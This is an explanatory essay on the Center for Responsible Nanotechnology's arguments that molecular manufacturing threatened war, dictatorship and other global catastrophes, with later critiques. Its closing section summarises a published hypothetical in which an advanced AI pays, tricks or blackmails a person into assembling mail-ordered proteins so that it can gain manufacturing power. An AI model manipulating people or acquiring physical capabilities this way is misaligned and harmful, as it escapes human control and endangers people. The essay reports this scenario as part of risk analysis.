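# The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's case that molecular manufacturing was an urgent global risk

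## Molecular manufacturing and the founding of CRN, 1986 to 2006

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a small volunteer organisation, in December 2002. CRN studied molecular manufacturing, a technology that did not yet exist, and tried to get governments to study it too. Molecular manufacturing would build products by guiding chemical reactions with programmable machines whose parts are a few nanometres (billionths of a metre) in size. CRN expected such machines to lead to cheap, computer-controlled factories that could make almost anything, including weapons and more factories. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix judged that this would probably create global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of serious worldwide harm to human well-being, up to and including extinction.

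Most of what people call nanotechnology has little to do with molecular manufacturing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), an article by Phoenix, distinguishes three uses of the word. Most working researchers mean small structures with new properties, such as fine particles and coatings, which Phoenix thought were about as risky as other new materials. Novelists mean tiny robots that can go anywhere and do anything, and CRN meant a manufacturing system. The introduction to CRN's later scenario series, on the news site Nanowerk, similarly contrasts ordinary nanoscale technologies, a loose collection of fields, much of it harmless and the rest harmful in familiar ways, with molecular manufacturing, which would bring new classes of problem. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy prefers "atomically precise manufacturing" for roughly the same idea.

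### From assemblers to factories

The American engineer Eric Drexler brought the idea to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could put atoms together to order and so build copies of themselves. In the book's best-known illustration, a swarm of assemblers floats in a vat of fluid and grows a rocket engine from a seed. Drexler also calculated how fast they might multiply. If each took a thousand seconds to copy itself, one would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. Within two days their mass would exceed the Earth's if they had enough chemicals, but the supply would run out long before then.

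Drexler soon abandoned the idea of a swarm. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) described machinery fixed in place, with parts moving along production lines much as in an ordinary factory. He later said in a comment on an article in the *Journal of Nanobiotechnology* that the ideas of 1986 were "thoroughly obsolete a few years later".

*Nanosystems* gave a mass, a volume and a copying time for a factory but said little about the robots that would join the parts or how anyone would control them. Phoenix, who had taken Drexler's Stanford class on the subject in 1988, according to an interview in Nanotechnology Now (2001), set out to fill these gaps. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) described a tabletop machine in enough detail to estimate its weight, power draw, failure rate and speed. Nearly all of CRN's later arguments are about this nanofactory.

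### Inside the nanofactory

The machinery has to be tiny because small tools are more productive for their weight. A tool shrunk tenfold in each dimension has a thousandth of the mass and can make roughly ten times as many movements a second, so it needs only a ten-thousandth of the time to make its own weight in product. In *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, Phoenix (2005) started from a two-kilogram scanning probe microscope, which can move single atoms with a fine tip. Placing ten carbon atoms a second, it would need some 300 million billion years to build its own weight. A tool a million times smaller in each dimension would need about ten seconds. Phoenix printed longer times for both, but these figures follow from his inputs. He thought even 10,000 seconds would be good enough, which is about how long an inkjet printer takes to print its weight in ink.

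In the 2003 design, the feedstock consists of small, simple molecules dissolved in the fluid that cools the factory. A fabricator, a device about 200 nanometres across, presses each molecule against a chosen spot on the workpiece so that a chemical bond forms there, a process called mechanosynthesis. The fabricator repeats this for about three hours, laying down as many as 1.4 billion atoms, mostly carbon in a diamond-like lattice, to make a "nanoblock" roughly its own size.

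A single nanoblock is useless on its own, so the rest of the factory joins them together. Small robots fit eight blocks into a cube twice as wide, larger robots fit eight of those cubes together, and after nineteen rounds the product is about 10.5 centimetres across and contains 144 million billion nanoblocks. The faces of the blocks have ridges that spread and lock as they meet, so the robots need only push the blocks together. Products can also leave the factory folded and open out afterwards, so a factory could make something bigger than itself, such as a bigger factory.

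The control system is deliberately simple. A central computer broadcasts the design down a branching tree to trillions of small computers, each controlling several thousand fabricators, and neighbouring small computers don't need to communicate. Because the layout is so repetitive, Phoenix estimated the whole factory's design file at around 100 gigabytes. Background radiation would keep breaking parts, and without spares, a cube of this machinery five thousandths of a millimetre wide would almost certainly fail within a year. Each group of 8,192 working fabricators therefore has 4,930 in reserve.

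The finished machine would measure a metre by a metre by half a metre, weigh under ten kilograms without its coolant, and produce four kilograms of goods every three hours. Phoenix estimates in the overview that it would need at least fifteen hours to copy itself. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by two theorists of the field, put the figure at twelve hours. Going from the first single fabricator to the first full-sized factory would take at least forty days of continuous fabrication, if every intermediate design worked first time.

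Phoenix stated openly that his design assumed a working fabricator. Nobody had built one, and whether anybody could was the main dispute about CRN's programme. He called the three-hour cycle "plausible, though not defensible" and warned readers to treat any numerical result with suspicion. The paper supports a narrower claim, that once a fabricator existed, the step to a factory might be short.

### Thirty doublings

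When factories can copy themselves, their number doubles with each round of copying. CRN called this exponential manufacturing. If a one-kilogram factory and all its copies each made one copy a day, there would be 2^30 factories after thirty days, a little over a billion. Phoenix estimated that his primitive design would use 140 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each kilogram it made. The world's power stations now generate very roughly 31,000 terawatt-hours a year, or 85 a day (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours).

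| Day | Factories | Electricity used so far | About the same as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.14 GWh | a year's use in fourteen American homes |
| 20 | 1 million | 150 GWh | a large power station running for six days |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 150 TWh | just under two days of world output |
| 38 | 275 billion | 38,000 TWh | more than a year of world output |

For nearly three weeks, hardly anyone outside the local electricity company would need to notice the factories' power use. But half of the thirty-day total falls on the last day, when the factories would draw about 75 terawatt-hours, most of what the world generates in a day. On day 31 they would need almost twice the world's daily output. Feedstock would become scarce at about the same time, because the half-million tonnes of new factory built on day 30 is about half the weight of plastic that the world's chemical industry makes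 daily. So once factories cost next to nothing, growth depends little on how many there are and mostly on how fast their owners can find energy and carbon.

CRN's answer to the energy problem was to have the factories build solar collectors. In an interview with the futurist Jamais Cascio, *Revolution in a Box* (Cascio 2006), CRN said that a nanofactory-built solar array should generate as much energy as was used to make it within a few days. In his design paper, Phoenix assumed 500 megawatts of sunlight per square mile of desert, averaged over nights and seasons, with half converted to electricity. At that rate, the thirtieth day's doubling would need about 12,500 square miles of collectors, an area slightly larger than Belgium. These would have to be built first, so the time they took to generate the energy used to make them would limit the rate of doubling. If that were three days, thirty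 doublings would take three months, which is slower than the simple calculation suggests but still extraordinarily fast.

The blogger selenite0, who worked through the 2003 design, thought the basic machine could work but would need so much supporting infrastructure that it could not copy itself at the speed Phoenix described. In Phoenix's paper, one tabletop factory gives off about 200 kilowatts of heat, so a thousand running at once would need some 200 megawatts, the output of a small power station. CRN was sometimes less careful in public than that paper was. It told Cascio that someone with one nanofactory could build thousands more "in a day or less". That would take about eleven doublings, or one roughly every two hours. The machine in Phoenix's paper needs twelve to fifteen hours for each doubling, so the claim only works for a later and much faster model.

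Claims about price need a similar correction. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the 140 kilowatt-hours needed to make a kilogram of product would cost fourteen dollars. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, expected the cost of most manufactured goods to fall towards that of raw materials and energy, or tens of cents per kilogram. Freitas (2006), in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, gave the same lower limit. Fourteen dollars would be a low price for a kilogram of computers but a high one for a kilogram of bricks. Cheaper goods would require more efficient factories or the solar collectors.

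### Grey goo

The best-known fear about nanotechnology in these years was "grey goo", machines that escape, feed on the natural environment and copy themselves without limit. Freitas called the resulting destruction ecophagy. Drexler had discussed the danger in 1986, and he spent much of the next two decades trying to shift attention away from it. In his *Journal of Nanobiotechnology* comment, he called the scenarios popular fantasies that had grown out of several quite different statements in his book. This slightly understates the book's role, since it used the term and warned that people could not risk certain kinds of accident with replicating assemblers.

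*Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a 2004 paper by Phoenix and Drexler in the journal *Nanotechnology*, made the revision formal. It argues that a runaway machine would have to move about, find and digest natural materials, power itself, and contain its own instructions and the means to carry them out, all inside one microscopic body. A nanofactory has none of these abilities. It sits on a table, takes purified feedstock and outside power, and produces a second nanofactory only when someone sends it the file. Even the fabricators in Phoenix's 2003 design, which could each build a device as complex as themselves, were fixed in place and had to be fed. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) drew the practical conclusion that systems that do not replicate themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture. Engineers would have no reason to build the dangerous kind of machine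 on the way to the useful kind, and it is hard to see how they could build something so intricate by accident.

That reasoning does not rule out someone building it on purpose. Phoenix had already written, in an article for the Federation of American Scientists, that small foraging replicators looked theoretically possible and that terrorists, saboteurs or irresponsible hobbyists might release them. Because the replicators would have no natural enemies, he expected them to do more damage than an invasive species, though probably less than an all-out war fought with nanofactory-built weapons. Freitas suggested that the authorities might even treat building such a device without authorisation as terrorism. CRN's early paper *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* treated the factory as the hazard and its products as largely safe. A car made by a nanofactory could no more turn into grey goo than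 a steel one could, but the factory would make whatever its program specified. CRN therefore kept grey goo on its list of risks but ranked it well below war.

### Between resignation and relinquishment

Phoenix became CRN's director of research, and Treder used the title of executive director. Phoenix had helped moderate the main internet discussion group on nanotechnology and was a senior associate of the Foresight Institute, so he was already part of Drexler's circle when he came to CRN. CRN had no paid positions. The founders told Cascio that they volunteered their time instead of pursuing paying careers, and they appealed for donations in the same interview.

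They described their position as lying between "resignation", giving up on managing the technology, and "relinquishment", giving up the technology itself. They wanted molecular manufacturing developed as fast as was safe and responsible, "not because we believe it is safe, but because we believe it is risky". They reasoned that somebody would develop it anyway, because armies would want it even if consumers did not, and because better tools made the work cheaper every year. In 2003 Phoenix guessed that a successful programme might cost billions of dollars then, but only $100 million a decade later. If abstaining only left the work to someone less careful, it would be more dangerous than developing the technology. CRN's argument depended heavily on the premise that nobody could enforce a worldwide halt.

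It also shaped CRN's reading of the precautionary principle, the rule that uncertainty about a danger is no excuse for failing to guard against it. CRN distinguished a strict form, which forbids any action that might pose a risk, from an active form, which asks people to choose the least risky realistic option. It rejected the strict form for ignoring the risks of doing nothing. To CRN, "responsible" development meant preventing an arms race and a monopoly, sharing the benefits widely, regulating environmental effects worldwide, and guarding against economic collapse.

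### The Thirty Essential Studies

CRN's main research proposal was *Thirty Essential Studies*, a list Phoenix drew up in 2003. Its abstract is reproduced in *Nanotechnology*, an entry in MERLOT, an online catalogue of teaching materials. The studies fall into five groups: fundamental theory, possible technological capabilities, bootstrapping (getting from the first crude tool to a full factory), the capabilities of the products, and policy. CRN gave preliminary conclusions along with the questions, and Phoenix's papers from 2003 to 2005 cover much of the same material.

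The basic theoretical question is whether mechanically guided chemistry can support a manufacturing technology at all. Phoenix argued that it can. His best experimental evidence was that Noriaki Oyabu's group had removed and replaced single silicon atoms using mechanical force alone. This showed that the elementary step is possible, but not that it can be repeated a billion times in a row. Phoenix acknowledged that Oyabu had not yet reported building a pattern of several atoms.

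Phoenix compared three possible chemistries: folded polymers such as DNA, solids built up in solution, and diamond-like solids built in vacuum. He thought polymers were closest to existing laboratory practice and diamond was potentially the strongest and fastest, although nobody had worked out and verified a complete set of reactions for building arbitrary shapes in vacuum.

CRN wanted to know how long bootstrapping would take, from the first fabricator to the first factory. Phoenix's estimate for the Federation of American Scientists, based on his own design work, was "well under a year". This is probably the most important number in the programme for policymakers, since it measures the warning time. It is also among the least certain, because it depends on hundreds of production cycles going smoothly with machinery that no one had debugged.

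Phoenix calculated that nanofactory products should be at least ten times lighter than conventional ones of the same strength. He also estimated that a computer as fast as the fastest machine of 2002, which drew 13 megawatts and filled a large building, would fit inside a cubic millimetre and run on two watts. On policy, he tentatively thought that a single international development programme might be the safest course.

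CRN urged researchers to carry out the studies in parallel, because studying them in sequence would have left policy until last and, in the words of the abstract, "our understanding points to a crisis". Treder (2005), in *Does 10% = Halfway?*, gave the timetable behind this urgency. Governments would have to understand the risks, make policy, and design and create institutions, some of them at the international level, where progress is slow. This could easily take twenty years, and the technology might arrive in ten or fifteen. On those figures the world was already late, and finishing the technical studies before starting on policy would add to the delay.

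No government took up the list, so CRN did what it could with volunteers. In August 2005 it announced a Task Force, which grew to more than sixty people from various disciplines, including Cascio. The members first wrote about their greatest concerns, in about twenty essays for the journal *Nanotechnology Perceptions* in 2006. Next came eight scenarios for how advanced nanotechnology might develop over fifteen years. When Nanowerk (2007) published them, it stressed that they were fiction and that CRN wanted readers to look for policies that would work in several of them.

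### The case against speculative ethics

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to this way of working in a 2007 article, *If and Then*. He criticized a habit of argument in the ethics of nanotechnology. A writer begins by saying that if some remarkable technology were possible, it would raise a certain problem. By the next paragraph, the writer has dropped the "if" and treats the problem as one that needs attention now. Nordmann thought this was harmful because ethical concern is scarce, and attention to incredible futures takes it away from developments already under way. In nanotechnology, those included the possible toxicity of particles that manufacturers were already putting into products.

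Treder had in effect replied two years earlier. He supported calls from business and environmental groups for more research into the health and environmental risks of nanoparticles. But when he asked whether CRN would be satisfied if governments set aside a tenth of their nanotechnology budgets for such work, he answered "Not even close". He argued that at least two sets of studies were necessary, one on nanoparticles and one on molecular manufacturing, and that the first would do nothing to prepare anyone for molecular manufacturing.

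Treder's reply is a fair, if limited, answer to the complaint about scarce attention. CRN never asked anyone to stop studying nanoparticles, and thirty studies would have cost very little beside the billions that governments were spending on nanotechnology. Drexler had made a complaint much like Nordmann's when he wrote that talk of grey goo was diverting attention from serious issues. He and Phoenix accepted that a remote scenario can crowd out a pressing one, but they considered molecular manufacturing pressing. Treder's reply is much weaker against the complaint about the vanishing "if", because his case for starting at once depends on the technology arriving in ten or fifteen years. If it were fifty years away, or impossible, twenty years of institution-building could wait, and studying nanoparticles would be a better use of attention.

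## CRN's argument for catastrophe, 2003 to 2008

CRN's fullest statement of its case was Phoenix and Treder's 2008 chapter *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, in the Oxford University Press collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The chapter covers war, economic disruption, oppressive government, radically enhanced minds, environmental damage and grey goo. Most of their argument concerns war and oppressive government, and they thought attempts to prevent either one might lead to the other.

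A machine that could build a prototype in hours and then mass-produce it with hardly any labour would be as useful to weapons designers as to anyone else, and Phoenix and Treder assumed that armies would use it. They knew of no published study of the weapons it could make, so they reasoned from general properties such as stronger materials, far smaller computers and the very large numbers in which weapons could be produced.

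### Why deterrence might fail

During the Cold War, a full-scale war could have destroyed both the United States and the Soviet Union, so neither attacked. Phoenix and Treder gave three reasons why such deterrence might not work again. The Cold War had only two main players, but they expected many countries to join a race for nanofactory-built weapons. Nuclear programmes are slow, costly and fairly easy for other governments to track, but a starter nanofactory would be easier to smuggle than a stick of gum and could build bigger ones on arrival. The balance of power could also shift so fast that no government would know what its rivals had. They conceded that this uncertainty might make governments cautious, but said it might also tempt them to strike before a rival pulled ahead.

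The argument depends mostly on cost and concealment, because cheap factories would let many countries join an arms race and arm quickly. But one factory is easier to hide than the industry behind an arsenal. If a thousand of the early machines, which would use a lot of power, ran in one place, at least the local electricity company would notice. More efficient machines, or factories scattered across an ordinary electricity grid, would be harder to detect.

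Treder (2005), in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, named trade as the other safeguard against a third world war. A country that could make nearly everything it needed from local materials would have less reason to stay on good terms with its neighbours. Trade in designs would continue, but designs are easy to copy, so it might cause as many quarrels as it prevented. Treder considered the possibility that countries with no need for imported oil would have less to compete for, but set it aside because the same factories would let each of them stockpile weapons.

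This is the least convincing part of the case. Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers in 1914 and went to war anyway. If trade restrains war less than CRN supposed, losing it matters less. Self-sufficiency would also remove some motives for war, and Phoenix and Treder did not weigh these against the motives for peace it would also remove.

Phoenix and Treder argued more convincingly that attackers would have less to lose from war. Today a country usually gains more from trading with an intact neighbour than from owning a ruined one. If the victor could rebuild quickly and cheaply, destruction would be less of a deterrent. Remote-controlled and partly autonomous machines would also spare the attacker's soldiers, which would make a war easier to start. Phoenix and Treder doubted that such machines would make war less bloody, because the machines could carry the fighting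 into places where civilians live. If opposing machines mingled and reacted faster than people can, they could start a war by accident.

### The incentive to strike first

Phoenix and Treder thought a lead of even a few months might be decisive if the leader had also prepared to design weapons quickly. The arithmetic supports them, at least on quantity. If capacity doubled every three days and there were enough energy and materials, a country three months ahead would have about a billion factories when its rival finished its first. The leader would know its advantage was temporary, so it would have a strong incentive to disarm everyone else while it could.

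They further argued that if every government accepted this logic, the first developer of the technology could infer that it was first, because an earlier developer would already have attacked. That brief certainty would encourage it to strike immediately.

The inference fails if an earlier developer chose to wait or was hiding. CRN had argued that hiding would be easy. Concealment also makes a disarming strike less attractive, because the attacker could never be sure of having found every factory.

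### Work and the speed of change

Phoenix and Treder saw economic disruption as a smaller danger that could make oppression easier. A nanofactory needs hardly any workers, and little capital because it can build its own replacement. Combined with cheap robots, nanofactories could in theory displace almost all jobs in manufacturing, extraction and transport, and many in services, even without major advances in artificial intelligence.

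Treder gave the size of some of the industries at risk. Steel was worth over $700 billion worldwide, individual consumers spent over $600 billion a year on energy, and semiconductor firms billed over $150 billion. He asked where the jobs would go if people could make electronics at home for about a dollar a pound, his figure for the raw materials alone.

These sums measure how much business would change hands, not how much people would lose. Cheap energy makes most people richer but hurts those who made their living selling expensive energy. Whether they found other work would depend largely on how much time they had. Phoenix and Treder thought that if the change came slowly, societies might develop new kinds of employment and new social systems. If it came quickly, large numbers of people could become "economically superfluous", with less reason to produce or invent and less protection against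 oppression. They thought the lost human potential might itself be a catastrophe, but only in an extreme case.

CRN had reasons to expect rapid progress, since a nanofactory could start making a new product as soon as it received the design file, with no retooling or retraining. But it also acknowledged that, without a determined development programme, supporting industries from design software to feedstock supply would probably grow unevenly and slow that progress.

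In his 2003 article for the Federation of American Scientists, Phoenix also expected a struggle over the gains. When a product costs far less to make than it is worth, whoever controls the design has a strong motive to shut out competitors. He predicted protectionism and widespread black markets, and cited the entertainment industry's trouble with copying as an early example. People who could not get cheap necessities would have good reason to steal or crack the technology.

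### Surveillance and dictatorship

Few governments would want their citizens to own an unrestricted nanofactory, because it would make any weapon in its files for a user with no skill. Phoenix wrote in the same 2003 article that once weapons or the factories that make them had spread, keeping them from guerrillas would require inspecting "literally every cubic millimeter" or continuously watching entire populations.

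The same factories would make surveillance cheap. In *A Time to Prepare*, Treder (2005) claimed that less than a million dollars would build networked computers for everyone in the world, and that another million would build networked cameras for governments to watch them. These figures roughly fit CRN's other numbers. At fourteen dollars a kilogram, a million dollars buys about seventy tonnes of product, or eleven milligrams for each of the 6.5 billion people then alive. Phoenix's cubic-millimetre computer would weigh under four milligrams even if it were solid diamond. Treder's claim leaves out the cost of installing the cameras and interpreting what they recorded.

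*Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (Umbrello and Baum, 2018) describes one of CRN's scenarios for how such a system might arise. A government makes millions of tiny surveillance devices for foreign intelligence and later uses them to watch its own people in the name of homeland security.

Phoenix and Treder described several routes from there to a world government. One country might win a first strike or a longer war, or international institutions and arms-control bodies might gradually take over from national ones. They saw two opposite dangers in such a government. It might stifle humanity, for example by restricting access to space so tightly that nobody could settle there. Or it might plan its controls badly and provoke a backlash. People would then be less able to handle the backlash because the controls had kept them from gaining experience with hostile uses. They counted even a permanent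 "humane" subjugation as a terminal catastrophe.

They said little about why such a government would last. Umbrello and Baum give the usual reason, which is that a world government would have no outside competitor to dislodge it. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought a hostile group was unlikely to take over the world this way as long as enough others also had the technology.

CRN expected war if many parties held the technology. Spreading it guards against a tyrant but increases the number of people who could start a war or commit a massacre. Restricting it has the opposite effects, and might not work. *Risks and Benefits of Molecular Manufacturing*, an unsigned press-kit page from Nanotechnology Now, describes a spiral in which tight controls create a black market, the black market arms criminals, and governments respond with more repression.

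### How likely CRN thought it was

Phoenix and Treder concluded that two risks "stand out well above the others": global war fought with nanofactory-built weapons, and domination by governments that had the technology. They wrote that the probability of at least one of these before the end of the century "appears to be high".

They gave no numerical probability, so this verdict is hard to test or compare with other people's estimates. It is also easier to defend than a prediction of one outcome, because it covers either dictatorship or war. The worry is dictatorship if a single country wins the race and war if no country does.

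Catastrophe could be avoided if many parties had the technology and none could profitably attack. That depends on how hard it is to defend against these weapons, which Phoenix and Treder called one of the biggest unanswered questions. They thought many parties could coexist, even with some unreliable ones among them, if defence turned out to be fairly easy. It is hard to see how they could judge the overall probability of catastrophe to be high without knowing how difficult defence would be.

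### From central control to open defence

CRN's first proposals relied on central control. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Treder (2003) proposed a self-contained, centrally controlled nanofactory that people could use widely without being able to misuse it. In his article for the Federation of American Scientists, Phoenix tentatively favoured a single international programme that would build tight technical limits into the technology and then distribute it widely. Poor countries would get basic goods quickly, and companies could sell other products at a profit.

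Phoenix thought the programme might even lead to arms control if nations could be kept from developing the technology on their own. That condition would be hard to meet, because the countries most tempted to run a secret programme are the ones whose participation matters most. He recognised part of this difficulty and wanted to begin early, before any country had an established programme to protect.

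In October 2003, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology called for an international body to oversee the technology's use in a press release, *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology*. Phoenix did not think one organisation could do everything. In *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology*, Phoenix (2002) distinguished "guardian" organisations such as armies, which may use force and deception, from businesses, which have to trade honestly, and open-source projects, which give their work away. He thought molecular manufacturing would need all three, and that an organisation that tried to follow more than one ethical code would fall apart.

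His guardians would need "broad powers to exert force on random people or property", and he thought it crucial that they be incorruptible. He suggested rules to keep them honest, such as a ban on trading. Such rules might not be enough, and a police force with these powers could itself become the oppressive government that CRN feared.

By 2006 the founders were more doubtful about controlling the technology. They told Cascio that even a worldwide dictatorship that kept it locked away would not be safe, because somebody in power might be "insanely stupid". They saw a substantial danger of disastrous abuse if even a thousand people or groups had access, and were not certain that a billion would make it much worse. They thought banning open-source designs might do little to reduce weapons but would probably slow the development of defences. They still refused to rule out regulation from above.

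In the 2008 chapter, Phoenix and Treder proposed a research organisation that would work on defences and share its results with everyone. Groups could then protect themselves without doing intensive military research of their own, and the organisation might attract scientists who would otherwise have worked on weapons. They suggested giving civilians a less powerful machine than a nanofactory, one that would assemble products from ready-made blocks about a thousandth of a millimetre across. This would be faster than building from molecules, and manufacturers could leave dangerous functions out of the blocks.

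Somebody would still have to control the nanofactories that made the blocks. And if defence remained much harder than attack, even good defensive research might not be enough. For that case, Phoenix and Treder could suggest only new institutions that would hold central power without becoming oppressive, or safer versions of existing institutions, and they admitted that both ideas had serious practical problems. In their conference abstract, they still thought the dangers might require some form of international regulation.

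### Would anyone get a clear lead?

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Mark Gubrud (1997) had already argued that any country was unlikely to gain a decisive lead. Research was spread around the world, and finishing even a few years early would be very expensive, so countries that could not afford a crash programme might not be far behind. Nuclear weapons would also protect countries that fell behind until molecular manufacturing was highly refined. Gubrud therefore expected several powers to develop it at about the same time.

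Phoenix and Treder cited this view and replied only that the matter was unclear. If Gubrud was right, a single country would be less likely to conquer the rest, but war might be no less likely, because he thought a contest between rough equals would also be unstable. Once a rival had begun a build-up, a country would fall behind by another factor of two for each round of copying it missed. If copying took fifteen minutes, the fastest time he mentioned, a two-hour delay would leave it outnumbered 256 to 1, at least until its rival ran short of materials or energy. If copying took twelve to fifteen hours, as it would for Phoenix's first factory, the same delay would put it only about a tenth behind. The pressure to start first therefore depends heavily on the copying time, which nobody knew.

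Gubrud was also worried about the oceans and space, where opposing forces could mingle. As these forces grew in number, the distance between enemies would shrink, and a side that attacked everywhere at once would gain more before the other could respond. He proposed verified arms control, agreed while nations were still at peace, and eventually an integrated international security system. He was more hopeful than CRN about inspection because he worried mainly about huge stocks of weapons, which are easier to find than one small factory.

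### Software and defence

A billion factories are of little military use without good designs. Phoenix and Treder conceded that it is much easier to paste a motor into a computer drawing than to control that motor in a real robot. They expected software to take up most of the work on "smart" weapons and thought it might limit how fast new ones appeared. A country could still make enormous quantities of existing designs, which might be enough to win a war. But software development would slow the rapid succession of new weapons that was supposed to upset deterrence. Gubrud thought advanced artificial intelligence could remove this limit. He feared that if such AI already existed when molecular manufacturing arrived, events would move too quickly for anyone to control.

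It remains unclear whether the technology would favour attack or defence. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a later assessment by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, raises the possibility that it would be better suited to defensive weapons, or to other weapons that pose less risk to humanity as a whole. Gubrud had pointed out, however, that although cheap deep shelters and large numbers of missile interceptors could protect people from a limited nuclear attack, they could also make a nuclear war look winnable and so speed up an arms race.

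Phoenix and Treder added one of their most important qualifications in brackets, writing that the argument for instability needed careful scrutiny because it could lead to "unnecessary and destructive attempts at pre-emption" if it was plausible but wrong. This was awkward for CRN, which was trying to persuade governments that the danger was real. A general who believes that rivals accept the case for striking first has a reason to strike, even if the case is mistaken. The research CRN wanted could expose such a mistake, but it would help only if governments waited for the results.

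### Umbrello and Baum's assessment

Steven Umbrello and Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, discussed many of the same issues in 2018 but asked more broadly whether molecular manufacturing would do more good than harm. They wrote its total value as a sum, V = G + ε + M + Σ + A + S + X. The first six terms stand for the sectors in the table below, in order, and X stands for everything else. They did not assign numbers to any of the terms.

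| Sector | Umbrello and Baum's assessment |
|---|---|
| Material wealth | Modest benefit, because extra goods add less to the lives of people who are already well off |
| Environment | Very large benefit, mainly from cheap solar power and the removal of carbon dioxide from the air |
| Military affairs | Large benefit if precise conventional weapons replace nuclear ones, large harm from rogue states and terrorists, tentatively a net benefit |
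| Surveillance | Unclear |
| Artificial intelligence | Probably a net harm, of uncertain size |
| Space travel | Large benefit, but less urgent |

They tentatively concluded that the technology would be beneficial overall, largely because of the environment, but stressed that this was not definitive. A larger risk from rogue actors or artificial intelligence could reverse the result.

They thought fears of an arms race might be exaggerated. Of about 200 countries, they counted ten that had ever built nuclear weapons and only two that had entered an open-ended arms race, and they saw no comparable race in chemical or biological weapons. The nuclear comparison is weak evidence against CRN, which expected trouble because nanofactories would be cheaper and easier to hide. Chemical and biological weapons are a better comparison, since they are easier to make in secret and most governments still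 have not built them. But armies have found limited use for those weapons, whereas a nanofactory could improve almost every weapon an army wants.

Umbrello and Baum counted all future people as part of society. On that basis, a high probability of permanent dictatorship or a terminal war would outweigh almost any gain from cleaner energy, so their tentative approval makes sense only if they thought these outcomes were much less likely than CRN did. The largest benefit they identified has also shrunk since 2018. Ordinary solar panels now compete with fossil fuels in much of the world without nanofactories, although removing carbon dioxide from the air is still expensive.

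## How CRN and AI-focused groups ranked the two risks, 2002 to 2026

Umbrello and Baum treated artificial intelligence (AI) as one of the things molecular manufacturing would affect. Many people who study the dangers of AI instead see molecular manufacturing as something an advanced AI might build. The two views lead to different priorities. If nanofactories come first and their computers make powerful AI possible, preparing for nanofactories is the urgent task. If AI comes first and designs the nanofactories, the outcome depends almost entirely on the AI.

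In CRN's early days, even people who worried about both nanotechnology and AI could rank nanotechnology higher. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, listed ways in which intelligent life on Earth might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a simulation we may be living in third, badly programmed superintelligence fourth and accidental grey goo sixth. He meant the order as a starting point for discussion, and it understates his concern about AI because it covers only sudden extinction. He also listed superintelligence among the ways an advanced civilisation could survive but achieve very little of what it could have, either because the machine has faulty goals or because a small group uses it to impose its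 own values.

Bostrom's reasons for ranking nanotechnology first also differed from CRN's. His leading scenario was a malicious person releasing replicators that destroy the biosphere, which CRN ranked well below war. He saw an arms race as a further danger that would remain even with defences against replicators. He was also more willing than CRN to support the use of force. If a laboratory had built a general-purpose assembler, and dangerous replicators were much easier to make than defences, he thought responsible countries should regulate the technology and make unwilling countries comply, with a pre-emptive strike as a last resort. Treder, whom Bostrom thanked for comments on the paper, later warned with Phoenix that a mistaken belief in the need for pre-emption could cause a war.

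### Two chapters in one book

In their 2008 chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Phoenix and Treder gave AI only a few sentences. They called it "a likely consequence of nano-built computers". This fits Phoenix's figures, which imply that such computers would need 6.5 million times less power than the fastest machine of 2002. They discussed AI alongside people with radically enhanced brains, who might keep their human competitive drives and do more damage than any demagogue or tycoon. They wrote that artificial minds might pose "similar issues", and referred readers to another chapter of the book for the risk from badly chosen goals.

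That chapter was Yudkowsky (2008), *Artificial Intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), began by warning against imagining an AI as a kind of person. He thought an AI could be deadly without ambition or hostility. If its goals took no account of people, it would have no reason to spare them, since "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". He called an AI with goals that keep people safe "Friendly".

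In Yudkowsky's argument, molecular manufacturing is a way for an AI to act quickly in the physical world. He imagined an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person and has learned to design proteins that fold into whatever shapes it needs. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, which make the proteins and post them to someone the AI has paid, tricked or blackmailed into mixing them. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that takes instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker. That machine builds a better one, and so on until the AI has full molecular manufacturing. Yudkowsky thought this might take about a week.

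A week is much shorter than even Phoenix's minimum of forty days, which was for a project that already had a working fabricator. Yudkowsky's AI would have to start without one. It could do roughly 19,000 years of thinking in that week, but its parcels would arrive no faster than usual, and each failed experiment would mean another delivery. The one-week estimate therefore depends on the AI working out the chemistry almost entirely by thought. Yudkowsky stressed that he had only imagined this route, and that an AI would look for another if this one failed.

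This makes the two chapters vulnerable to different objections. If nanofactories turn out to be impossible, most of CRN's case fails. Yudkowsky's argument would lose one example, because it needed only some fast way to act on the world, and molecular manufacturing was the most likely one he could think of.

### Which should come first

Yudkowsky wanted Friendly AI to arrive before nanotechnology. He argued that halting a technology usually requires everyone to agree, and slowing one down requires a large majority, whereas a single well-funded group can speed one up. He therefore thought it more useful to ask which technologies should come first than whether to develop them at all. He expected a Friendly AI to help with nearly any problem, including the dangers of nanotechnology. Nanotechnology would supply enormous computing power, which would let people build an AI by brute force without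 understanding it, and would do nothing to make that AI Friendly.

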